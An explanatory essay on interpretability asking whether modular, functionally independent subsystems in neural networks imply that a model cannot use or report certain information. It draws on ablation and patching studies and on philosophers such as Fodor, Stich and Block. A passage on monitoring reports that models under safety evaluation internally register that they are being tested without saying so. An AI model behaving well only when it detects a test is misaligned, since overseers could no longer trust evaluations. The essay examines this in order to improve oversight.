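# From modular structure in neural networks to claims about what a model can represent or report

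## The inference from separate subsystems to missing access

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights set by training rather than by hand. Researchers often find modular structure, where disabling or altering one part of a network has little effect on the tasks that another part serves. A subsystem is any part singled out for study, whether a set of neurons, a group of layers or a set of directions in the space of the network's internal values. Two subsystems are functionally independent when disabling or altering either one leaves the other's tasks largely unchanged.

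Neuroscientists have long tested for this kind of independence with double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the test to artificial networks and found subsystems made of directions, so that each of two functions can be disrupted without the other even where the same neurons take part in both. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for separate sets of neurons in six language models. Disabling the neurons that mattered most for one task cut accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%.

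The independence of two subsystems does not by itself establish that information in one is unavailable to the other, to the model as a whole, or to what the model can say about itself, though any of these may be true in a given case.

An invented example makes the gap easier to see. One subsystem of a language model tracks how many brackets are open at each point in a text, so that the model closes as many as it opened. Another subsystem answers questions about the text, such as who wrote a letter or what a function returns. Nobody has found this pair in a real model, but because the example is invented, we can choose the facts about it and check which conclusions still follow.

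### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the sequence, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. Each layer then adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

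A layer contains two sorts of machinery. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. If h(ℓ) is the vector at some position as it enters layer ℓ, then roughly

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ),

where the attention term depends on the vectors at this position and at earlier ones, all at the same depth. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, works through a case in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses to the Anthropic paper. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up what it has stored about Jordan at the token "Jordan", basketball and Chicago alike, before any word has indicated that the sport is what matters. Later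 positions then retrieve the part they need.

A forward pass is one run from input tokens to next-token scores. Within it, information moves up through the layers and forward through the positions, never down or back. An attention head in layer 20 can read what earlier positions hold at layer 20, but not what layer 60 later writes there. When the model emits a token, that token joins the input, and the next pass starts from the longer text. A result computed only near the top of the network can therefore reach the bottom layers once the model has written it down. Written reasoning, in which a model sets out intermediate steps before its answer, uses this loop, and over many passes it can let the model use results that no layer could have used in a single pass.

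Transformers have no built-in barrier between subsystems that share a residual stream, so later layers could in principle read whatever an earlier subsystem writes. But they do so only if their weights respond to the direction that encodes the information, and training may never have produced such weights. Nanda expects a concept that many circuits write and read to have one consistent direction at each layer. He thinks a concept that only one circuit writes and only one other reads might lie along a direction that nothing else uses.

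### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations, which are its internal values on a given input. If a probe can recover the number of open brackets from the residual stream, the count is decodable. But the probe is not part of the network, so its success doesn't show whether anything inside the network also reads the count.

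Ablation removes part of a network's activity to see what fails. Researchers set a neuron to zero or to its average value, or they subtract the part of an activation vector h that lies along a direction v of length one, which leaves h − (h·v)v. If the model then leaves brackets unclosed but still says correctly who wrote the letter, the ablated part matters for closing brackets but not much for answering that question.

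In patching, the experimenter replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding value from another run or for another concept. Suppose the internal count from a text with five open brackets is put into a text with three. If the model now closes five, it uses the count, which a probe could not have shown. Similarly, for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the component of the activations that stands for "spider" with the one for "ant". The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, although the prompt contains neither word.

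Patching neurons one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is slow in a large network, so Han and colleagues estimated the effects with attribution patching. They ran each problem in two versions with different correct answers. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by a gradient, which is the rate at which the gap between the two answers' scores changes as that neuron's activation changes. This covers every neuron at once but treats the network as linear around the point where the gradient is computed. Han and colleagues therefore used it only to choose neurons, the top 0.1% for each of 46 tasks. They then swapped in those neurons' activations from the alternative version and measured the effect on accuracy.

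### The argument and its missing premises

Let A be the bracket-tracking subsystem, B the question-answering subsystem, and X the number of open brackets. The argument runs:

1. A and B are functionally independent.
2. A carries X.
3. So B cannot use X.
4. So the model cannot report X.

Experiments can support the claims that A and B are independent and that A carries X. Each inference drawn from those claims needs a further premise that the experiments have not established.

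The inference from independence to "B cannot use X" assumes that X reaches B neither from A nor from anywhere else. This assumption is the isolation premise. An ablation experiment does not test it, because ablation measures only what B needs for the chosen tasks. Suppose the model is tested on who wrote the letter and which town it came from. Neither question requires a bracket count, so disabling A changes no answers, and the finding of independence is correct. But if the model is then asked how many brackets are open at the end of the fourth line, B may well read A's count to answer, and the earlier tests would not have revealed this. B might also have its own source for X, since attention lets it go back to the brackets in the text and count them.

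The language neurons in the study by Han and colleagues may be a real case of this. Disabling them cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks outside language by less than 0.5%, the cleanest separation of the four domains. But of the four groups, only the language neurons have a substantial presence in the early layers, and Han and colleagues suggest that they parse the input into a representation that later reasoning systems use. If that is right, the language subsystem constantly supplies the others with input, even though the subsystems look almost wholly independent under ablation. Han and colleagues base this suggestion on the neurons' location and did not trace the parsed content from one subsystem to another. The ablation also disabled only a tiny fraction of the network, so most of the parsing may have survived it. In that case the result is also weak evidence that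 the subsystems are isolated, because reasoning could depend on the parsing and still be almost unaffected.

The step from "B cannot use X" to "the model cannot report X" rests on a different assumption, that any report of X would have to come through B. This is the sole-route premise. It can fail even if B is completely sealed off from A. The model may have another subsystem, one that describes the layout of code for instance, which does read the count. Or the model may write the text out bracket by bracket with a running tally, and the tally, being now part of the input, is as available to B as any other word. (The argument also moves here from what a part lacks to what the whole lacks, a move that is risky in its own right.)

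A model that recounts the brackets states the right number without using A's count. It has reported X if X is simply the number of open brackets, but not if X is the state of the bracket tracker, since information held in an internal state is reportable only when the model can state it correctly *because of* that state. People who argue about whether models have access to their own processing usually care about this stricter reading, under which a correct answer is weaker evidence than it looks.

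Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that comes close to the bracket case. Given passages with lines of a fixed width, the model continued the text and broke its own lines at about the right column. It could also state the line length when they asked, such as 46 characters for one passage. Across eleven passages, it did both tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Altering the model's activations changed the stated length from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks when the model was just continuing the passage. The alteration thus separated reporting from line-breaking in one direction, even though the model could report the count. The alteration cannot show whether the model's answer drew on the same count that governs the line breaks or on a second one produced to answer the question.

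### Fodor's modules

Philosophers of psychology debated a similar inference long before language models existed. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor listed nine features of the mental systems he called modules, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. He counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine to an appreciable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes two of the features, informational encapsulation and limited central accessibility, as closely related because both restrict the flow of information, though in opposite directions.

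An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and the information it stores itself, not information held elsewhere in the mind. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after one has measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal does not seem to reach visual processing.

Central inaccessibility means that a subsystem's intermediate states are unavailable to general reasoning and report, although its final output may be obvious. For example, a listener understands a sentence but has no access to the sequence of sound and word representations that probably produced that understanding.

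Speech perception also seems to be inaccessible without being encapsulated. When the first sound of a word is missing, listeners hear "wheel" in "The *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "The *eel is on the orange". Defenders of encapsulation can explain simpler cases by saying that the speech system consults its own store of English words. Here both words are in that store, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the system does use the wider context. Listeners still have no access to the steps that produce what they hear. Peter Carruthers, who holds that the mind is modular throughout, keeps inaccessibility in his conception of modules but drops encapsulation in Fodor's sense.

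A long-division program can be encapsulated without being inaccessible. If it receives two numbers, uses only its own rules, and prints every remainder as it goes, it takes in no other information, but all its intermediate steps are visible from outside.

Carruthers also made an argument very similar to the one about A and B. He reasoned that if one system had access to another's internal operations, nobody could alter those operations without also altering the system that has access to them. Systems that can change separately therefore cannot have access to each other's internal operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a monitoring mechanism could work in the same way whatever the details of the processing it monitors. In the long-division program, for example, a programmer can rewrite the division routine without changing the line of code that prints the remainders.

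Both combinations fit the bracket example. If the tracker receives only bracket characters, but the question-answering subsystem can read its running count, then the tracker is encapsulated and its count is accessible. If the tracker instead uses everything the model has computed about the text, including whether a bracket belongs to a smiley face, but outputs only a signal that makes a closing bracket more or less likely, then it is unencapsulated and its count is inaccessible. In both cases, disabling the tracker doesn't change the answer to "who wrote the letter?"

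In Fodor's terms, the argument starts from dissociability, the psychologists' term for functional independence. "B cannot use X" is a claim that B is encapsulated, at least with respect to X. "The model cannot report X" is a claim that A's states are centrally inaccessible. Encapsulation would help explain why two systems dissociate, so a clean dissociation is some evidence for it. How much evidence depends on what else could have produced the same result. In a transformer, the most likely alternative explanation is that none of the test tasks called for the information.

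### Where the inference does its work

A self-report is a model's statement about its own states or processing. When one subsystem makes a decision and another explains it, their separation is a poor reason to dismiss the explanation, because the outcome of the decision can pass from the first subsystem to the second. Shared structure is still a reason to take a self-report more seriously. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a criterion that could count in a report's favour, which is whether the decision and the self-report share computational structure. Researchers can check this without examining the report's content. A self-report can also be accurate without coming from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training included that fact,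 without inspecting its own architecture.

The inference also affects what developers expect monitoring to catch. Questioning a model, or reading its written reasoning, can reveal only what the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" in models undergoing safety evaluations, which they interpreted as recognition of the test, even where the outputs did not mention it. Nanda expects their method to help generate hypotheses during audits, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. The harm from a bad inference is clear when the information at issue is "this conversation is a test" rather than the bracket count. If the subsystem that chooses actions could not use that information, good behaviour under test would be better evidence of good behaviour in deployment. But a developer who concludes from an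 ablation result that the subsystem cannot use it has assumed the isolation premise in the case where it most needs checking.

The inference also appears in debates about machine consciousness, mostly because of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processors. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, describe those processors as encapsulated and treat reportability as a key sign that information has entered the workspace. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same set of commentaries, list specialised modules among the theory's conditions and point out that the Anthropic paper claims no evidence of clearly encapsulated ones. Finding functionally independent subsystems would not provide that evidence, for the reasons that apply to the brackets. Butlin and his co-authors also distinguish access,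 meaning availability for reasoning and report, from subjective experience. On their view, a model could turn out to have access while it remained an open question whether it had subjective experience.

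## Stating what the information is supposed to be inaccessible to

The claim that a bracket count is inaccessible does not specify which part of the system would use the count, for what purpose, or under what conditions. Suppose one researcher sees a language model close every bracket it has opened and concludes that the count is accessible. Another asks the same model how many brackets are open, gets wrong answers, and concludes that the count is inaccessible. The first researcher means that the layers that score the next token can use the count to close brackets. The second means that the question-answering subsystem cannot use the count to state a number without working it out in writing. Both claims could be true of the same model, and neither would show whether the count is available for some other task.

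Philosophers have met the same problem in studying human minds, since a person often has a piece of information in one sense and lacks it in another. They differ in how they specify what the information is inaccessible to.

### States cut off from inference and awareness

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the word "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause a person's beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Native speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but usually can't say how they made the judgement. Stich thought it plausible that some system in the mind stores information about the grammar that the speaker can't access. He also cited the vision researcher Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When Julesz shifted a patch of one copy sideways, viewers saw the patch float in front of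 the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must register how the two images differ, but the viewers were aware only of the depth.

Stich argued that beliefs have two properties that these states lack. People can normally report what they believe when asked, if they are paying attention and want to cooperate. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to support almost any conclusion. Suppose r is a rule in a speaker's mental grammar, and the speaker comes to believe that if r is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A speaker who believes r will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but one who merely stores r will not.

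Subdoxastic states need not be completely isolated from beliefs. The stored rule still leads to beliefs about which sentences are grammatical, but it leads to few others, and few beliefs can affect it. Stich thus describes limits on both the information that leaves a subdoxastic state, as in central inaccessibility, and the information that enters it, as in encapsulation. He treats both limits as matters of degree.

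The bracket count would be subdoxastic in this sense if it made closing brackets more likely but the model could not use it as a premise. To check, a researcher could tell the model that any file with more than three open brackets on line ten will crash, and then ask whether this file will crash. This test differs from asking for the number because the model has to combine the count with a new fact.

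The philosopher Gilbert Harman had defended a view that would remove the distinction, on which perception involves inference at every stage, starting with the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that inference relates only beliefs, he concluded that even retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich agreed that perception may well involve inference, but he rejected the premise that only beliefs take part in it. He also denied that the dispute was just about a word, because anyone who calls all these states beliefs still needs a term for the ones a person can report and reason from freely. Similarly, if researchers show that a subsystem of a network does something like inference, they have not yet shown that anything outside it can use the intermediate results.

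Stich suspected that report and free inference go together because of some shared mechanism, but he had no argument for this. A later online essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imaginary person who can report a piece of information but does not infer freely from it. The person is disposed to judge that a certain principle of syntax holds, and believes that if it holds then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A language model's bracket count might likewise be available for report but not for free inference, so a model that states the number correctly may still fail the question about the crash.

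One of Stich's examples also raises a doubt about whether asking people a question reveals what they already believed. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs that were almost identical, except that the pupils were enlarged in one. The men found that one more attractive but generally couldn't say what differed. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, but Stich did not think this would show that they had believed all along that the pupils differed. Being asked for your mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief you already had, whereas a question about the pupils more likely starts a new process of forming a belief, in which the earlier state may play some role. A question about brackets may likewise start a new count instead of retrieving the tracker's.

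### Access as a relation between systems

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, used Stich's idea of inferential promiscuity to define access consciousness, which concerns what a creature can do with the content of a state. He distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience. A state is access-conscious if, because the creature is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block did not require control of speech, because he wanted to allow access-conscious states in chimpanzees, but he thought report was often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

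On this definition, access is a relation. Block illustrated it with a model of the mind in which specialised modules handle things like faces and spatial layout, while an executive system directs reasoning, action and speech. Whether a module's content is access-conscious depends on whether it reaches the executive system and on what that system is disposed to do with it. Nothing that happens inside the module can make the content access-conscious. The same thought can therefore be accessible at one time and not at another, much as Block's car is accessible to him now but not when his wife has it.

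Block argued from blindsight that access requires more than an effect on behaviour. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they can reliably guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal when an experimenter offers them those two options. They can't use the information as a premise or act on it unprompted, so Block does not count this influence on their guesses as access.

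Several commentators thought that Block had set the bar for access too high. Graham wanted a weaker notion that would include blindsight, and Flanagan had proposed "informational sensitivity" instead. Block replied that people may define access as they choose. He wanted to know whether access and experience ever occur separately, and on the weaker definition blindsight would trivially count as access without experience. That defence is fair for his purpose, but a researcher who applies his definition to language models also adopts a threshold that he set for a different question. If the count's only effect is to bias a model's choice when a prompt offers "three" or "four", it is inaccessible by Block's standard but accessible by Flanagan's.

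Block says that a state is not access-conscious if it affects reasoning only by causing a second state with the same content, because the content has to be available *directly* in virtue of the original state. If the bracket tracker copies its count to another representation, and the question-answering subsystem reads only the copy, then the tracker's own state fails Block's test even though the count is available. Reportability is less strict, because an answer based on the copy still depends on the original state.

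### Access tables

Block's definition names a user of information, the executive system. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, focus more on purposes and conditions. They start with the reverse phone book, which lists people by number instead of by name. It has the same entries as an ordinary phone book, but a reader can find out at once who has a given number instead of searching hundreds of pages. Memory often works in one direction too. In their example, Jack can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H.

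It is hard to describe Jack by listing his beliefs. He should be able to answer both questions if he believes that Beatrice Ogden is the person in 23-H, and neither if he doesn't. Elga and Rayo therefore replace the list with an access table. Each row pairs a situation in which the person has to act or answer (an elicitation condition) with the information immediately available to them there. Philosophers call the general view fragmentation because it divides one state of mind into several bodies of information.

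The conditions can differ in how a person answers as well as in what they are asked. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with a visual disorder who can't turn a card to match the angle of a slot, or say what the angle is, but orients the card correctly when posting it through the slot. The information a person has under one condition can even conflict with the information they have under another. Competent cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but most of them describe the opposite when they explain how to ride.

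In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) turn the table into a theory of choice. Each condition c has its own probability function P_c, and a rational person in that condition takes the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c. Suppose someone knows the word "dreamt" but can't think of an English word that ends in MT. Her table has one row for when "dreamt" is on her mind and another for when it isn't. P_c gives a high probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling in the first row and a low probability in the second. Elga and Rayo think that when she solves the puzzle, information she already had becomes available for a new purpose.

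Critics object that an access table may only list what a person does in each situation, which would explain nothing. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They offer no procedure for finding that balance. For a language model, we can partly check a row by testing it on new wordings. A row for "asked how many brackets are open" is worth having if it predicts the model's answers when the question is worded in ways nobody has tried yet.

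Elga and Rayo also warn that the rows need not correspond to mental modules. Jack's two rows might come from a single memory that is easier to search by name. A table also doesn't show whether the information existed before the question was asked. Elga and Rayo compare this to buying a book from a seller who may ship it from a warehouse or print it on demand. Which one happens doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants the book quickly, but the equivalent question about a model does matter to someone who wants to know whether its answer came from its bracket tracker.

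The table for the invented bracket model therefore needs an extra column for the user. Suppose the text so far has four open brackets, and the tracker subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones.

| Purpose and conditions | Information accessible | User |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text correctly | Four brackets are open | Later layers that raise the score of a closing bracket |
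| Answer "how many are open?" at once | Nothing about the number | The question-answering subsystem |
| Answer after written steps | Four brackets are open | The question-answering subsystem, which reads a tally in the text |
| Answer at once after fine-tuning (further training) on bracket questions | Four brackets are open | A retrained question-answering subsystem |
| Explain how it arrived at the count | Nothing about the method; the model wrongly describes going through the brackets one by one | The question-answering subsystem |

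In this example, the model cannot state the number when it has to answer at once, but it can when it may write out its steps. Even then, the tally it writes may not come from the tracker. Fine-tuning changes the network, so the fine-tuned model's success is evidence about what the original could learn to do, not what it could already do. An explanation requires information about the method, and the tracker can follow a method without representing it anywhere.

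Part of such a table is already known for a real model. In the line-width experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, altering the activations changed the length the model stated but not where it broke its lines, so the rows for answering and for continuing the text conflict. Elga and Rayo describe a comparable case, in which a witness picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless one. "The witness is confused" would also describe someone with the opposite pattern, and only the table distinguishes the two.

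### Usable information

Access tables record what information is available, but they don't measure how much of it a given user could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that takes the user's computational limits into account. The standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, is the amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y for a user with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, because a user with enough computing power could decrypt it.

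In their notation, X is what the reader sees, such as an activation vector, and Y is what the reader tries to predict, such as the number of open brackets. The set V, called the predictive family, contains the functions that the reader can use. Each function f in V takes either a value x or the symbol ∅, which stands for no input, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The probability that f gives to y after seeing x is f[x](y). The reader must also be free to ignore the input: if some function in V ever outputs a certain set of probabilities, V must contain a function that outputs the same probabilities whatever it sees. The definitions are then

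H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The term −log₂ f[x](y) is a penalty in bits. It is 0 if the reader gave the true value a probability of 1, and 1 if the reader gave it a probability of one half. E averages the penalty over the cases that occur, and "inf" (infimum) is the lowest average that functions in V can reach or approach. H_V(Y | X), the predictive conditional V-entropy, is the uncertainty that remains for the best reader in V when X is given. H_V(Y | ∅) is the uncertainty without X, and subtracting H_V(Y | X) from it gives the predictive V-information, I_V(X → Y).

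V-information is never negative, because the reader can always ignore X. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals Shannon's measure if V contains every possible function. Seeing X can still make the prediction worse on a single example, so the version of the measure for individual examples, described in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), can be negative. The notation has an arrow from X to Y because the measure depends on direction. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, so X may be highly informative about Y for a limited reader even when Y is nearly useless for predicting X.

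Two coin flips show how information can be present but unusable. Let a and b be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let Y = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and let X be the pair (a, b). Y is as uncertain as a fair coin until we know the pair, which determines it. The pair therefore carries 1 bit of Shannon information about Y, although neither a nor b alone carries any.

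A linear reader computes a score z = ua + wb + c, where u, w and c can be any numbers, and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its penalty is L(z) when Y is 0 and L(−z) when Y is 1, where L(z) = log₂(1 + e^z). Y is 0 for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose scores are c and u + w + c. Y is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose scores are u + c and w + c. Both sets of scores have the same average, m = c + (u + w)/2, so raising the average score where Y is 1 raises it equally where Y is 0. Since L curves upwards, the average penalty over the four pairs is at least ½[L(m) + L(−m)], which is at least L(0), or 1 bit. Setting u, w and c to zero achieves 1 bit by giving Y = 1 a probability of 50% for every pair. This prediction doesn't depend on the pair, so the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

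A reader with one hidden layer can compute p = max(0, a + b) and q = max(0, a + b − 1), then combine them.

| a | b | Y | p | q | p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column equals Y. If the reader uses the score z = k(p − 2q − ½), its penalty in every case is log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)), which approaches 0 as k grows. The remaining uncertainty is therefore 0, and this reader gets the full 1 bit from the same pair that gave the linear reader no information. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of information about Y but little that a limited reader can use.

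If the linear reader is given p and q instead of a and b, it can compute p − 2q, so it also gets 1 bit, although p and q depend only on a and b. Shannon information cannot grow in this way, because by the data processing inequality I(t(X); Y) is at most I(X; Y) for any function t. Xu and colleagues use decryption as an example of how V-information can grow. Decryption adds nothing to the message, but a reader who could learn almost nothing from the encrypted text can learn a great deal from the result.

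The same thing can happen between the layers of a transformer. Suppose the residual stream entering layer 10 holds a and b along separate directions, and the MLP in that layer computes p and q. A linear probe recovers no information about Y before the layer and 1 bit after it. A researcher who probed only the earlier point could say that no linear reader there can use the information, but not that the information is unavailable to the model. Later computation cannot restore what a bottleneck has removed, so if only a gets through, no reader can predict Y better than chance.

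The choice of V also affects how well researchers can estimate the measure. They must fit the reader to a finite set of examples, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for richer families, which can overfit, but a family that is too simple may miss the relation between X and Y.

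The definition takes the best function in V, which may not be one the network computes. For a question-answering subsystem with fixed weights, V should contain only that subsystem and the constant guesses the definition requires. If fine-tuning is allowed, V should contain every function the training could produce. Suppose the number of open brackets is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its entropy is 2 bits. The tracker's activations could then contain 0 bits of information about that number that the fixed subsystem can use, and 2 bits that the larger family can use. A linear probe measures the information usable by a third family, the linear functions.

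In the other rows of the bracket table, written steps change X, because the question-answering subsystem now receives a tally as well as the original text. Asking how the model arrived at the count changes Y from the number to the method, so activations that give a reader the full 2 bits about the number may still give it no information about the method.

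## Establishing that two subsystems are functionally independent

The argument about brackets assumes that the tracker and the question-answering subsystem are functionally independent. To establish this, researchers have to identify which neurons or directions make up each subsystem, then show that each subsystem still performs its tasks when they disable the other. Many studies of modularity take only the first step, and they use different criteria for it. Some papers therefore call subsystems independent if they are weakly connected, and others if they are rarely active together, but neither property guarantees that one subsystem can work without the other.

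### Grouping units by their connections

Some earlier work ignored what a network does and looked only at its weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. They looked for a division of the neurons into groups C₁, C₂ and so on with a low normalised cut:

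ncut = sum over i of (strength of links from C_i to other groups) / (total link strength of C_i's neurons).

Each fraction is the share of a group's link strength that leaves the group. Trained networks typically divided into groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The second comparison matters because training changes the sizes of weights, which could affect the score by itself.

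Two groups of neurons are "independent" here if little of the total weight crosses between them. But a single connection may be enough to carry a bracket count, since the count is one number. This definition is also harder to apply to transformers, because neurons in different layers have no direct weights between them and mostly interact through the residual stream.

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) groups units by function in two ways. "Upstream" measures group units that respond similarly to changes in the input, and "downstream" measures group units that have similar effects on the output when changed. In small, fully connected networks, the different upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did the different downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups.

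Suppose several units respond to brackets, but some help to close brackets while others help to describe the layout of code. An upstream measure, which groups units by what they respond to, would make them one module, while a downstream measure, which groups units by what they affect, would split them. This matters for claims about access because only the downstream measure gives evidence about where the information is used, and only for the outputs the researchers chose to measure.

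### Neurons that matter for the same tasks

Studies of large language models more often start from tasks. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains that are thought to depend on separate networks in the human brain. The language tasks include making a verb agree with its subject. The formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program will print. The physical tasks include judging whether an object will float, and the social tasks include judging how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

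Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance.

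The averages hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

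The last two columns show the effect of disabling a domain's neurons. For social reasoning, the two columns did not differ significantly (p = 0.074), so the main evidence for a separate social subsystem is the overlap.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary and prompt formats, which could produce overlap without shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by prompt similarity, and the best of four similarity measures reached an index of only 0.39. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, an old model that handles the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. In that model, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Both results suggest that the modules reflect what the larger models compute and not just what the prompts are about.

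The separation depends heavily on how many neurons count as important. When Han and colleagues widened the selection from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, the one model where they repeated the ablations at this threshold, disabling the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. They thus found a small number of highly specialised neurons in a network where domains otherwise share a lot of neurons.

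The size of the effects also depends on what replaces the disabled activity. In the main experiments, Han and colleagues swapped in activations from a version of the problem with a different answer, which removes information but also pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When they used each neuron's average value instead, the loss in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Performance still dropped more on a domain's own tasks than on the others. But most of the original loss seems to have come from the misleading activations, so that loss is a poor measure of how much the model needs these neurons.

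For questions about access, the study's biggest gap is that Han and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, and only at the last token of the prompt. They did not examine attention heads, which are an obvious place to look for information passing between subsystems.

### Separate neurons without separate functions

A small overlap between two sets of neurons is weaker evidence of functional independence than it looks. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They divided text by academic subject (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and separately by language (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code). For each neuron, they calculated each category's share by dividing the neuron's average activity on that category by the sum of its averages on all four categories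 in the division. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each category, and they called a neuron selective if one share exceeded 60%.

None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models was selective for a subject, whereas between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons were selective for a language. Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2% of neurons that most favoured each category and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons. For languages, the damage was almost entirely confined to the language whose neurons were zeroed. In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the prediction penalty by 8.58 nats per token on Chinese text (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and by 0.013 nats on English text.

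Depending on the model, zeroing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others. Zeroing the neurons for elementary science lowered accuracy on all four subjects. Yet the four sets of neurons barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of at most 1.6%, and a linear probe could identify the subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy. This is possible because a ranking always has a top 2%, and the neurons slightly more associated with biology will differ from those slightly more associated with history, even if the model uses all of them for both.

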